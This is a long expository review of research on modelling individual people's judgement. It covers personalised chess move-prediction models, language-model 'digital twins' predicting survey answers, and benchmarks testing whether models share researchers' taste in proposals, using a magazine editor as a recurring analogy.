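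Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned Maia-2 on 1,100 "prototype" players, the 100 most active in each rating group, with a separate embedding for each player. This made the network respond to differences between people as well as between rating groups. They then trained a second network to recognise the prototypes from their moves. Given a new player's games, this network finds the prototypes who play most similarly, and a weighted average of their embeddings becomes the new player's initial embedding. Further training on the new player's games adjusts only the 128 numbers in that embedding.

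On 110 new players, Maia-2 matched 51.5% of moves. Maia4All matched 53.2% after 20 games, an individual gain of 1.8 points. Neither of Maia4All's two steps achieved much of this gain alone. When Tang and colleagues only adjusted an embedding in the ordinary Maia-2, accuracy reached 51.9% after 20 games. When they matched players to prototypes but skipped the final adjustment to each player's own games, it was 51.7%, so knowing which other people a player resembled helped very little by itself.

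Tang and colleagues describe their method as 250 times more data-efficient than personalised Maia because it needed 20 games, rather than 5,000, for a similar gain. The comparison is fair for the first couple of points. But going from 20 games to 500 added less than half a point, whereas personalised Maia eventually gained 4 or 5 points from very long histories. The method also achieves its gain from 20 games only because each prototype had already supplied up to 2,500.

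They tried the same approach on prose, using 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, as the prototypes. They tested it on 30 new authors with little text in the collection, using 2,000 tokens from each. Starting from similar prototype authors improved the predictions for 22 of the 30, but only slightly.

The population baseline has since risen. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, a newer rating-level model, matches 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 matches 52.0%. That gain is as large as the best gains from personalising the original Maia, and it required no profile of any player. Part of the gain comes from reading the previous seven positions as well as the current one. *Otter* (2026) describes a small network that also takes account of time. A player's recent moves may reveal some of their habits, so a good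 population model could already capture part of what the older studies credited to personalisation.

### The strongest players

The claim about taste mostly concerns exceptional people, but when McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried their method on grandmasters, they didn't get the gains they had found with amateurs. They suspect that the best players choose nearly optimal moves so often that a model of human habits has little advantage over an ordinary chess engine in predicting their moves.

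Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, gave Maia-2 a new embedding for each of 16 great players, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and it fell slightly for three of the players. Even that gain may not come from learning individual players' habits, because the baseline was Maia-2's embedding for everyone on Lichess rated above 2000. The new embeddings could have improved on it just by learning how grandmasters play.

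Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move accuracy is a poor measure of style because it compares the model's single best guess with the move the player happened to make. A player may choose different moves in the same position, and accuracy lowers the score of a model that varies in the same way, as it did with the editors who split 60–40.

Their alternative compares overall patterns of play. They describe each move by the board before and after it, reduce that description to a point on a flat map, divide the map into a 15-by-15 grid and count the moves in each square. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures the difference between the model's pattern and the player's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, and sets by different players differed by at least 0.101.

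On this measure, Maia-2 averaged 0.159 and the new embeddings 0.141. Sogliuzzo and colleagues then added a search, so the program looked ahead before choosing a move. The divergence fell to 0.101, but accuracy dropped sharply to 26.3%.

It's hard to accept that a model has become more like Kasparov when it disagrees with him on almost three moves out of four. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search may just smooth out the pattern. They don't report results for the unadjusted Maia-2 with search, so the improvement might have nothing to do with the individual player. The divergence of 0.101 is also no smaller than the one between the two most similar players in the study. Because the grid is so coarse, a model could score well by making the right kinds of move in the wrong positions, much as an imitation editor might cut the right number of anecdotes from the wrong articles. They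 are still right to criticise accuracy as a measure, but theirs isn't yet good enough to replace it.

In a larger effort, Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, fine-tuned a network on 14 elite players, using up to 20,000 games each. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points, with changes ranging from −0.5 for Bobby Fischer to +3.2 for Hikaru Nakamura. Badanin concludes that the attempt "mostly failed" and blames a shortage of games. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was 2.4 points for Anatoly Karpov, with about 3,100 games, and 0.4 for Alireza Firouzja, with almost 20,000. Many of the amateurs in the earlier study also gained more from no more games than Firouzja had.

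The model imitating Nakamura improved the most at matching his play, but it also lost the most playing strength, about 40 rating points against Stockfish.

Badanin also trained a single network to follow written instructions, including "play like" followed by a player's name. For all ten current players, the network predicted moves better with the right name than with a wrong one. On new games, it matched 54.6% of moves when given the player's name, compared with 55.5% for the separate fine-tuned copies. So one network can learn several players' habits and use the right ones when given a name. However, it had trained on those players' games with their names attached, so the result is a better guide to imitating famous critics than to imitating an editor the model has never encountered.

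### Recognising a player and predicting a move

A model that fails to predict almost half of a player's moves can still identify the player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personalised networks on 100 games by one player and picked the network with the most correct predictions. This identified the right player 98% of the time. Accuracy was 95% without the first five moves by each side and 55% with only the moves after the fifteenth, while a random guess would be right 0.25% of the time. Openings therefore provide much of the information that identifies a player, but not all of it. Blunders alone were enough to identify the player 99% of the time.

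McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, used a network built only to recognise players. Given 100 games, it picked the right player out of thousands in 98% of cases. The network was trained on amateurs but also worked on grandmasters, so grandmasters have recognisable habits, even though personalising a model barely improves predictions of their moves. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, picked the right player out of 47,864 in 94% of cases, also from 100 games. Their models of individual players matched between 45% and 69% of those players' moves.

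Recognising a player is easier than predicting their moves because small tendencies add up over many positions. Suppose that in a certain kind of position most players push the pawn at the edge of the board 3% of the time, and one player does so 6% of the time. The best guess for that player is still some other move, so knowing about the habit doesn't make predictions more accurate. But over 1,000 such positions, the player pushes the pawn about 60 times, while others would push it about 30 times. A record with 60 pushes is roughly 170,000 times as likely to come from this player as from a typical one.

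Habits that do change the best guess add up in the same way. Suppose the right player's network is correct on 55% of moves and a wrong player's on 50%. If moves are independent, the right network's expected lead after $m$ moves, measured in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{0.05\,m}{\sqrt{(0.55\times0.45+0.5\times0.5)\,m}}\approx 0.07\sqrt{m}$$

With that difference in accuracy, a single move is almost no help in identifying the player. Over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, the right network leads by 200 correct predictions, or 4.5 standard deviations, which is usually enough to stand out among 400 candidates. McIlroy-Young and colleagues derive a more cautious guarantee that, with the same accuracies, just under 20,000 moves are enough to find the right one of 400 players with at least 90% probability.

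*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) measured both abilities in eight elite players, using two methods of adjusting a network to each player. With either method, each player's version predicted that player's new moves better than the other seven versions did. But the improvement over the unadjusted network was tiny. If the unadjusted network gave the player's actual move a probability of 50%, the player's own version would typically give it 50.3% with one method and 50.5% with the other.

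With the first method, a network adjusted to a different player still predicted a player's moves better, on average, than the unadjusted network. About a third of the small gain therefore came from something the eight players had in common. Judging a model of one magazine editor against the general public has the same problem, which arose here even though Hanna's baseline had trained on other professionals' games.

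Hanna also excluded all real games between the eight players from training, then had the adjusted networks play one another. With the second method, the mix of openings moved closer to that of the real games for 27 of the 28 pairs, and matching each network to its own player fitted the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. The mix of wins, draws and losses hardly changed. The method had learned mainly which openings each player prefers.

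### Where the comparison with editing breaks down

A chess player chooses from a list of legal moves, usually a few dozen at most. The editor's options aren't listed in advance, and they include cutting the anecdote, halving it, moving it to the end or asking the writer for a different article. A model of her has to generate an option before choosing it, and the chess studies don't test whether a model can do that.

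The editor also leaves far less evidence than a chess player. Five hundred recorded decisions would be a good archive for an expert like her, but a chess player makes that many in about a dozen games. Maia4All works with nearly that little data, but only because it starts from 1,100 players with long histories. To copy the method, her publisher would need the archives of many other editors. A study of research choices, discussed later, also starts from a population model.

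Another difference could make it easier to personalise a model to an editor. Chess players all want to win, and many positions have only one sensible move, so players often agree for reasons other than taste. Editors have less of a common goal. If their decisions depend more on private taste, as the ratings of abstract paintings did, then training on a good record of one editor's decisions could improve predictions more than training on one player's games does. But no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish exists for magazine articles, so researchers couldn't sort the editor's decisions into good and bad ones and check whether the model had learned both.

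## Survey studies: predicting how a particular person will answer

Survey researchers usually have far less information about each person than a chess record provides, but they can ask about almost anything. In the usual design, they create a "digital twin" by pasting a person's interview or past answers into a prompt and asking a language model to answer new questions as that person would. They then compare its answers with the person's own. Any gain in predicting that individual therefore has to come from what the prompt contains.

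Two large studies appear to disagree about how well twins predict people's answers. In one, the twins matched people's answers more than 80% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again later. In the other, the correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, and a twin built from over 500 answers was hardly more accurate than a model given no information about the person. Some of this disagreement arises because the studies used different measures. The rest seems to depend mostly on how closely the new questions relate to what the person has already said.

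### Interviews with a thousand Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours, following a script that other researchers had written for a different project. The script started with the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The figures cited earlier on how often people repeat their own survey answers come from a later version of this study.

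The model received the interview, the person's survey answers, or both. Before asking it to predict a survey answer, the researchers removed that question from the prompt. For personality questions, they removed every question about the same trait. They scored the model on 150 General Social Survey questions, which had a little over three options on average. The model had to pick the same option as the person.

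The first analysis used GPT-4o, and the latest version repeats it with Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT-4o column shows the model's accuracy divided by how consistently the person repeated their answers two weeks later. The last column shows how much of the gap between the accuracy of predictions based on demographics and the person's consistency Claude Opus 5.5 closed.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o, relative to own consistency | Claude Opus 5.5, exact matches | Share of gap closed (Opus) |
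|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% | 60.4% | – |
| Survey answers | 82% | 69.3% | 47% |
| Interview | 83% | 69.4% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 72.8% | 65% |
| The person, two weeks later | 100% | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing by consistency allows for the fact that people change their answers, but it doesn't subtract the population baseline. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing that by the consistency rate of 79.5% gives 75%, so a score of 83% is much less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o did no better than this baseline when given only demographics. The interview did improve predictions, though, and with both sources the newer model closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency.

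Most of the gain came from what people had said rather than how they had said it. When the researchers replaced the interview with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Randomly deleting 80% of the interview lowered it to 67.1%. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This kind of prediction is useful but has little to do with taste.

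Fine-tuning improved predictions further, raising the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, from 69.0% to 75.2%. The researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions and gave it each new person's interview and survey record. The same training with only demographics in the prompt reached 62.2%. As with the chess model that adapted to a player from twenty games, a small amount of personal information helped more when the model had first learned how people differ on the task.

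### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that several of them helped create. It contains the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to well-known biases. Participants spent an average of 145 minutes answering the questions over four sessions.

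The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring by algorithm and willingness to share news articles. They registered the studies' 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 people took part. Each person's twin, a copy of GPT-4.1 with that person's full record in the prompt, answered the same questions.

Here "accuracy" measures closeness and doesn't require an exact match. If a person answers $h$ and the model predicts $t$,

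$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{average of }|h-t|}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is off by one point therefore scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The second measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome across everyone who answered it. It shows whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

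| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between predictions based on the full record and those based on 14 demographic facts. The full record did raise the correlation to 0.20, but that is still low. The model given no information about the participants reached 0.08, because different participants saw different versions of some questions and its predictions varied with the wording.

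The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 25.2% of the scale away from its human's answer, but only 17.5% away from the answer of a model given no personal information, and 13.2% away from that of a twin given only demographics. Peng and colleagues compare the model to a Bayesian whose prior is too strong, because a person's record moves its answers in roughly the right direction but not far enough from its default.

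### What accuracy and correlation reward

If half the people answer 3 on the seven-point scale and half answer 5, a model that always guesses 4 misses everyone by one point. Its accuracy is 0.833, but its guesses don't distinguish one person from another. The table compares this model with others.

| Model's guesses | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 0.833 | Undefined; Peng and colleagues count it as 0 |
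| A coin toss between 3 and 5 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 4 for people who answer 3, and 6 for people who answer 5 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 3 or 5, correct for 60% of each group | 0.867 | 0.20 |
| 3 or 5, correct for everyone | 1 | 1 |

The first three models have the same accuracy, but one of them separates the two groups perfectly. Its only error is predicting a point too high, which a handful of real answers would be enough to correct. No such correction would help the model that predicts 4 for everyone. Correlation is therefore the better measure of whether a model has learned anything about individuals.

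The fourth model also illustrates the main result. In this example, a model with a correlation of 0.20 puts people in the right group 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is too inaccurate for an editor to use at her magazine.

Real outcomes in the mega-study show the same difference between correlation and accuracy. For predictions of how much participants felt a lack of control, using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

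### Why the two studies seem to clash

The two studies define "accuracy" differently, since always guessing 4 in the example would score zero if the model had to match answers exactly. They also calculate their headline correlations differently. For personality and the economic games, Park and colleagues correlated the model's answers with a person's answers across questions, one person at a time. Peng and colleagues correlated them across people, one question at a time.

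Suppose fifty editors grade the same ten manuscripts and mostly agree on which are strong. If a model predicts each manuscript's average grade for every editor, its predictions will correlate well with each editor's grades, because they rank the manuscripts in roughly the same order. But its predictions don't show which editors liked a manuscript more than the others did, because they are the same for all fifty.

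The latest version of the interview study includes both kinds of correlation. The table gives them for Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview in the prompt.

| Task | Across questions, within a person | Across people, within a question | People's own retest, across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

In the games, the correlation within a person mostly measures how well a model predicts which games lead people to hand over more money. On that measure, the model with only demographics did better than the model with an interview (0.56 against 0.48). The interview model did better on the correlation across people, but both models did poorly (0.11 against 0.04).

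Changing the direction doesn't remove all of the disagreement, however. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.57 when the model had an interview and 0.64 when it had both sources. The correlation between people's own answers and their retest answers was 0.76. These figures estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes, and such estimates tend to be somewhat higher than ordinary correlations, but the difference from 0.20 is far too large for that to explain.

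The difference in tasks probably explains most of what remains. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion, family and long-held political attitudes, which people discuss when they tell a stranger their life story. A twin in the mega-study had to work out from a personality test and a pricing exercise whether somebody would share a particular news article. To check how well such outcomes could be predicted from the records, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model, XGBoost, separately on each one. Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 people's answers to the question it was predicting, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is rather good. These results suggest that no model could have done much better than the twins with the same records.

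The studies also use different baselines. Park and colleagues divide their score by how consistent people are in their own answers, which raises it. Peng and colleagues do not make this adjustment, and compare their figures with random answers and with models given less information. People's own inconsistency must account for some of the gap between 0.20 and 1.

### What each side says about the other

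Peng and colleagues object that the interviews are private, so outsiders can't check how far people had already answered the test questions in them. They add that a famous survey may be in the model's training data, and one of their own results supports this second worry. People tend to stay with whichever option is already selected, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic question about organ donation and none in a less familiar one about green energy, while the human participants showed the reverse pattern. The twins apparently answered in line with the published literature.

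This is a serious problem for anyone using twins to find out what people in general will do. It is less damaging to the claim about individuals, because a model can learn from published survey results how Americans tend to answer but not how one participant answered. Overlap between the survey and interview questions is a more serious concern for that claim. Park and colleagues say they screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions as duplicates. They have published their code and aggregate results, and researchers can apply for the survey answers, but the interviews remain closed to protect participants' privacy.

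They also ran the other team's tests on their own simulations. Given only demographics, the model matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues had found. Given the interview and the survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So a rich record can move a model away from its default, at least on this survey. It didn't in the games, where none of the prompted simulations came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice for each game.

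Three members of the interview team, including Park, founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. They disclose this and say that the study's design, data collection and first analyses came before the company. Their critics, by contrast, include people who built Twin-2K-500, so the critics' disappointing result concerned twins made from their own data.

### Newer models and richer records

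Better models have helped a little. Exact matches from the interview alone rose from 65.7% with GPT-4o to 69.4% with Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 on the mega-study. None of these improved much on the original twins, and the best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

How closely the record relates to the questions seems to matter more. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose. It holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone, on subjects such as employment, family and household equipment. They hid 183 questions and had three models with downloadable weights predict the answers. On the same two measures as the mega-study, the best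 accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.59.

That correlation is three times the mega-study's, but the hidden questions came from the same panel as the answers in the prompt. Anyone who knows a person's job, income and household can deduce quite a lot about their other answers to a household survey. A better model is unlikely to explain the difference, because newer models improved the mega-study's twins only a little.

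Kinzinger and Hartmann also varied how much of the record the model saw, adding the most informative questions first. They measured informativeness by how evenly people's answers spread over the options, because a question that everyone answers the same way can't distinguish between people. Adding questions kept helping, but by less and less, and the most informative three quarters provided most of the benefit. With the full record, all three models were more accurate when given the person's actual questions and answers than when given a written summary of the person. Having the model reason before it answered improved the correlation but left accuracy unchanged.

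Results from Psych-201, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments, are less encouraging. Across several families of models, the later stages of training made models worse at matching human behaviour, and instructing a chatbot to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions of individuals. This fits the suggestion that a chatbot answers as its trained Assistant character unless something shifts it out of that character.

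### Unusual people

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. This is closer to the editor's case than predicting from a survey record, because the model has to infer a person's answers from their writing. Predictions made with the posts were not consistently better than those made without them or than the general population's scores, and adding more posts did not steadily improve them.

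They also looked separately at people with low, middling and high scores on each trait. The models were most accurate for people in the middle. For people at the extremes, their predictions often stayed near the centre of the scale, or were good at one end and bad at the other. Average error can hide these failures. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always predicts 3 is exactly right for a person who scores 3 but off by two points for a person who scores 5. If most people score near 3, its average error will still be low.

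The same arithmetic may explain why the two large studies differ on political moderates. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for moderates, but moderates were among the people the interview-based model predicted worst. Measuring closeness instead of exact matches favours people near the middle of the scale. Moderates' answers also changed more over the two weeks, which made them harder to match exactly.

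People with extreme personalities aren't necessarily exceptional at anything, but they differ from the crowd, as do the people the pooling argument is about. A good average score is least reassuring for such people. The models in this study (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral) are mostly old, and a current model might infer more from the posts. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's trait scores directly, it turned them into consistent answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests the harder part was working out the person's traits from the posts.

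### Matching the group without matching the person

Randomly reassigning digital twins' answers among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged but remove all information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this point to separate two questions that studies of twins often treat as one: whether twins reproduce a result, and whether they could reduce the number of real people a researcher needs.

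Researchers used Twin-2K-500 to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies with digital twins, which are AI simulations of individual people. They added a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe the other party thinks of them, because knowing a person's party should help the twins predict that person's answers. The twins could reproduce average effects but predicted little about which people would differ from the average. Newer models and richer descriptions of people improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

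The reason is partly mathematical. When a researcher wants to estimate an average, predictions that correlate with people's answers at $r$ can replace at most a fraction $r^2$ of the people, however many predictions there are. At a correlation of 0.20, that is 4%. At 0.59 it would be 35%, which might be worth having. Wang and colleagues also note that real answers can correct a twin's average error but can't add information about individuals that the twin's predictions lack.

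The same pattern appeared in a task that involves something like taste. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they work, built an agent from each interview, and had the workers and their agents evaluate ideas for new AI products. The agents approximated the spread of opinion in the group but failed to reproduce each worker's own evaluations. Wang and Siu call them "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". They think such agents may be good enough for a first screening of ideas, where the overall reaction matters, but unsuitable for learning what one user wants.

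This result casts some doubt on the view that a relevant record is enough, because people's accounts of their work should be relevant to which work tools they would like. One possible reason for the result is that the workers described their habits but didn't judge any products, so the agents had no examples of the kind of judgement they had to predict.

### From survey answers to expert judgement

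These studies support the last step of the pooling argument, that information about a person can restore some of what general training leaves out. Given the right material in its prompt, a general model can move from the typical answer towards that person's. The gain is large on some surveys and very small on others, so results from one kind of question don't reliably predict results on another.

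An editor's decisions could be harder to predict than survey answers. Many survey questions ask about a fact or a settled attitude, and political attitudes tend to go together, so knowing one helps predict others. Knowing that an editor dislikes semicolons may not help predict whether she likes anecdotes. Her decision also depends on the manuscript, which the model has to read accurately before it can apply her preferences. Most of an editor's work is judging whether something is good or bad, and correlations in the mega-study were lower when people had to make that kind of judgement.

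Her twin would also have to beat the baseline set by editors of similar magazines, which is probably harder than beating a demographic baseline on a survey. With only one editor, the publisher can't calculate a correlation across people, but it could have several other editors mark the same manuscripts and then check how well the model predicted her differences from their average.

On the other hand, an editor who makes the same kind of decision every week may be more consistent than a member of the public answering an unfamiliar question, which would give a model more to learn. She also has an archive of real decisions, and none of these studies gave a model anything quite like that. The survey records are mainly what people say about themselves, and the economic games show how poorly such statements can predict what people do with real money. Park and colleagues therefore suggest adding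 observed behaviour to interviews. For the editor, that would mean putting her marked-up manuscripts in the prompt before a two-hour conversation about her principles. Studies that simulate one rater's comparisons, discussed later, come closer to testing this.

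## Benchmarks: do models share experts' judgement of research proposals

Choosing what to research resembles the editor's work more than answering a survey does, because a researcher decides whether a proposal deserves months of somebody's time, much as the editor decides whether to publish an article. But research choices are hard to score. A chess engine can grade a move at once, whereas a research project may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. Benchmark builders therefore have to rely on the opinions of experts, who disagree a great deal about proposals.

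General models have so far been rather bad at matching researchers' preferences. Small models trained on a field's record of publications and citations do much better, and in one study beat a panel of experts.

### Confident judgements about AI safety

The TASTE benchmark, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each of 45 questions. Language models, with some human review, narrowed each set of 80 to three, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones.

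Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the resulting 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again, each time reporting how confident they were. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

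| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first judgements agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. The benchmark's headline rise to 68% counts only the confident judgements made after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, so luck may account for some of the rise.

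Judging from transcripts of the discussions, about 37% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, unclear writing, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the question, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A conversation can clear up a misreading, but differences in expectations and priorities would probably remain, and these are much closer to what people mean by research taste.

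For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. This left 92 pairs, for which they estimated human agreement at 77%. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both, so they estimated agreement indirectly by sampling each proposal's score separately from researchers in the other pair. Among the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

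Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. These figures imply that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

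Part of the failure seems to come from a misplaced habit of following the prompt. Judging by their written explanations, when both proposals answered the same question, models often favoured the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them to judge the research instead. Removing the question improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. The selection of proposals may also have put models at a disadvantage. Language models had already discarded the candidates they rated lowest, so the researchers may have been judging mainly differences that models find hard to detect.

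### What a consensus target leaves out

As with the editors who split 60–40, disagreement among experts limits how well a model of their consensus can predict one of them. Suppose each researcher independently picks the group's preferred proposal with probability $p$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

When agreement is 53%, $p$ is about 0.62, so a model that always predicted the group's preference would match a single researcher only about 62% of the time. When agreement is 77%, this limit rises to about 87%. Both limits are lower if some pairs are clearer than others. A score of 60% on the unfiltered judgements would therefore have been close to the best a model of the consensus could achieve.

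The filtering is sensible for a test of shared judgement, because without it nearly every model would score equally badly. But it also removes much of the difference between individual experts. If ten editors marked the same articles, one might keep long, wandering openings that the others would cut. A benchmark that included only the decisions other editors were likely to share would probably leave hers out, so a model could score very well without any information about her taste.

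However, Baig and colleagues didn't check whether the researchers agreed on each pair. They kept confident judgements with large score gaps because researchers usually share such judgements, so the labels may still include some confident opinions that the others would reject. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none. The answer key therefore mostly reflects two people's judgement, on questions where their colleagues tended to agree with them. Those two may be the best judges in the group, or they may only be the most confident.

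When Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences in the prompt, only some models improved. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut, which is fair for a test of general judgement, but it would be a reasonable start for a model of one researcher.

### What a field goes on to publish

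A benchmark can be based on what researchers did next instead of on opinions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models search the literature of four areas of computer science, frozen at the end of 2025, and write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

Citation matching measures how much the reference lists of proposals and papers overlap. It averages each proposal's overlap with its closest paper and each paper's overlap with its closest proposal, then combines the two averages. Idea matching splits each abstract into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It then counts how many parts of the human papers also appear in a similar proposal, giving more weight to parts that papers rarely share.

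The human level comes from scoring the 2026 papers against one another in the same way, and it is itself low. In machine learning systems, the papers scored 20.8% on citations and 13.6% on ideas, and only about 4% shared an approach with another paper. The models averaged about 26% of the human level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. The models found the problems researchers worked on far more often than the approaches researchers took.

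The models' smaller populations explain at most part of their lower scores. Most held 300 proposals, compared with between 1,136 and 5,188 papers in a field, which could reduce the number of matches. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some populations to the size of the field, the scores levelled off far below the human level. People who published in 2026 also had an advantage that is harder to remove. They could read one another's new work and respond to the same events, whereas the models could search only the literature up to 2025. Some of the human level probably reflects this shared information rather than shared taste.

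I also doubt that matching a field's ideas is a good measure of taste, because Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. One possible reason is that a vague proposal resembles more papers than a specific one. The measure would also give a low score to a brilliant researcher whose ideas nobody else was pursuing.

Eleven experts also assessed the quality of 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers scored 4 points higher on presentation and 20 points higher on expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that shared an idea with a paper and 26 points for those that didn't. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not opportunities that researchers had overlooked.

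That is plausible on average, but the evidence isn't strong. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-written, so they may have marked down work they recognised as a model's. People had already carried out the research in the papers, and failed ideas are less likely to be published, which would raise the papers' apparent chance of success. The gap in overall rating was 11 points whether or not a proposal had a human counterpart. Most of the six models were also small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so we can infer little from these results about the strongest models of 2026.

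### Predicting the next step of a particular project

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, come closer to the choices of particular people. They extracted the goal, main results and authors' suggestions for future work from each of 19 machine-learning papers. They then paired each suggestion with a plausible one from a similar paper, making 80 pairs, and asked eight models which direction the project should pursue next.

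Each model judged every pair in both orders. It counted as agreeing with the authors only if it picked their suggestion both times, which a random guesser would do 25% of the time. Agreement ranged from 45.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 67.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models picked the other suggestion both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. In the rest, their answer changed with the order.

Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in one order only, and chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time. Counting each changed answer as half right puts the models on a similar scale, with scores from 55% to 76%. The people and the models answered different sets of pairs, and most of the people had only a bachelor's degree, so the comparison is very rough. But it gives no sign that models are generally worse at the task than people with some experience of machine learning.

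A much simpler rule would have agreed with the authors more often than any of the models did. Always choosing the suggestion closer in meaning to the project description, according to a standard measure of text similarity, would have picked the authors' suggestion in 80% of pairs.

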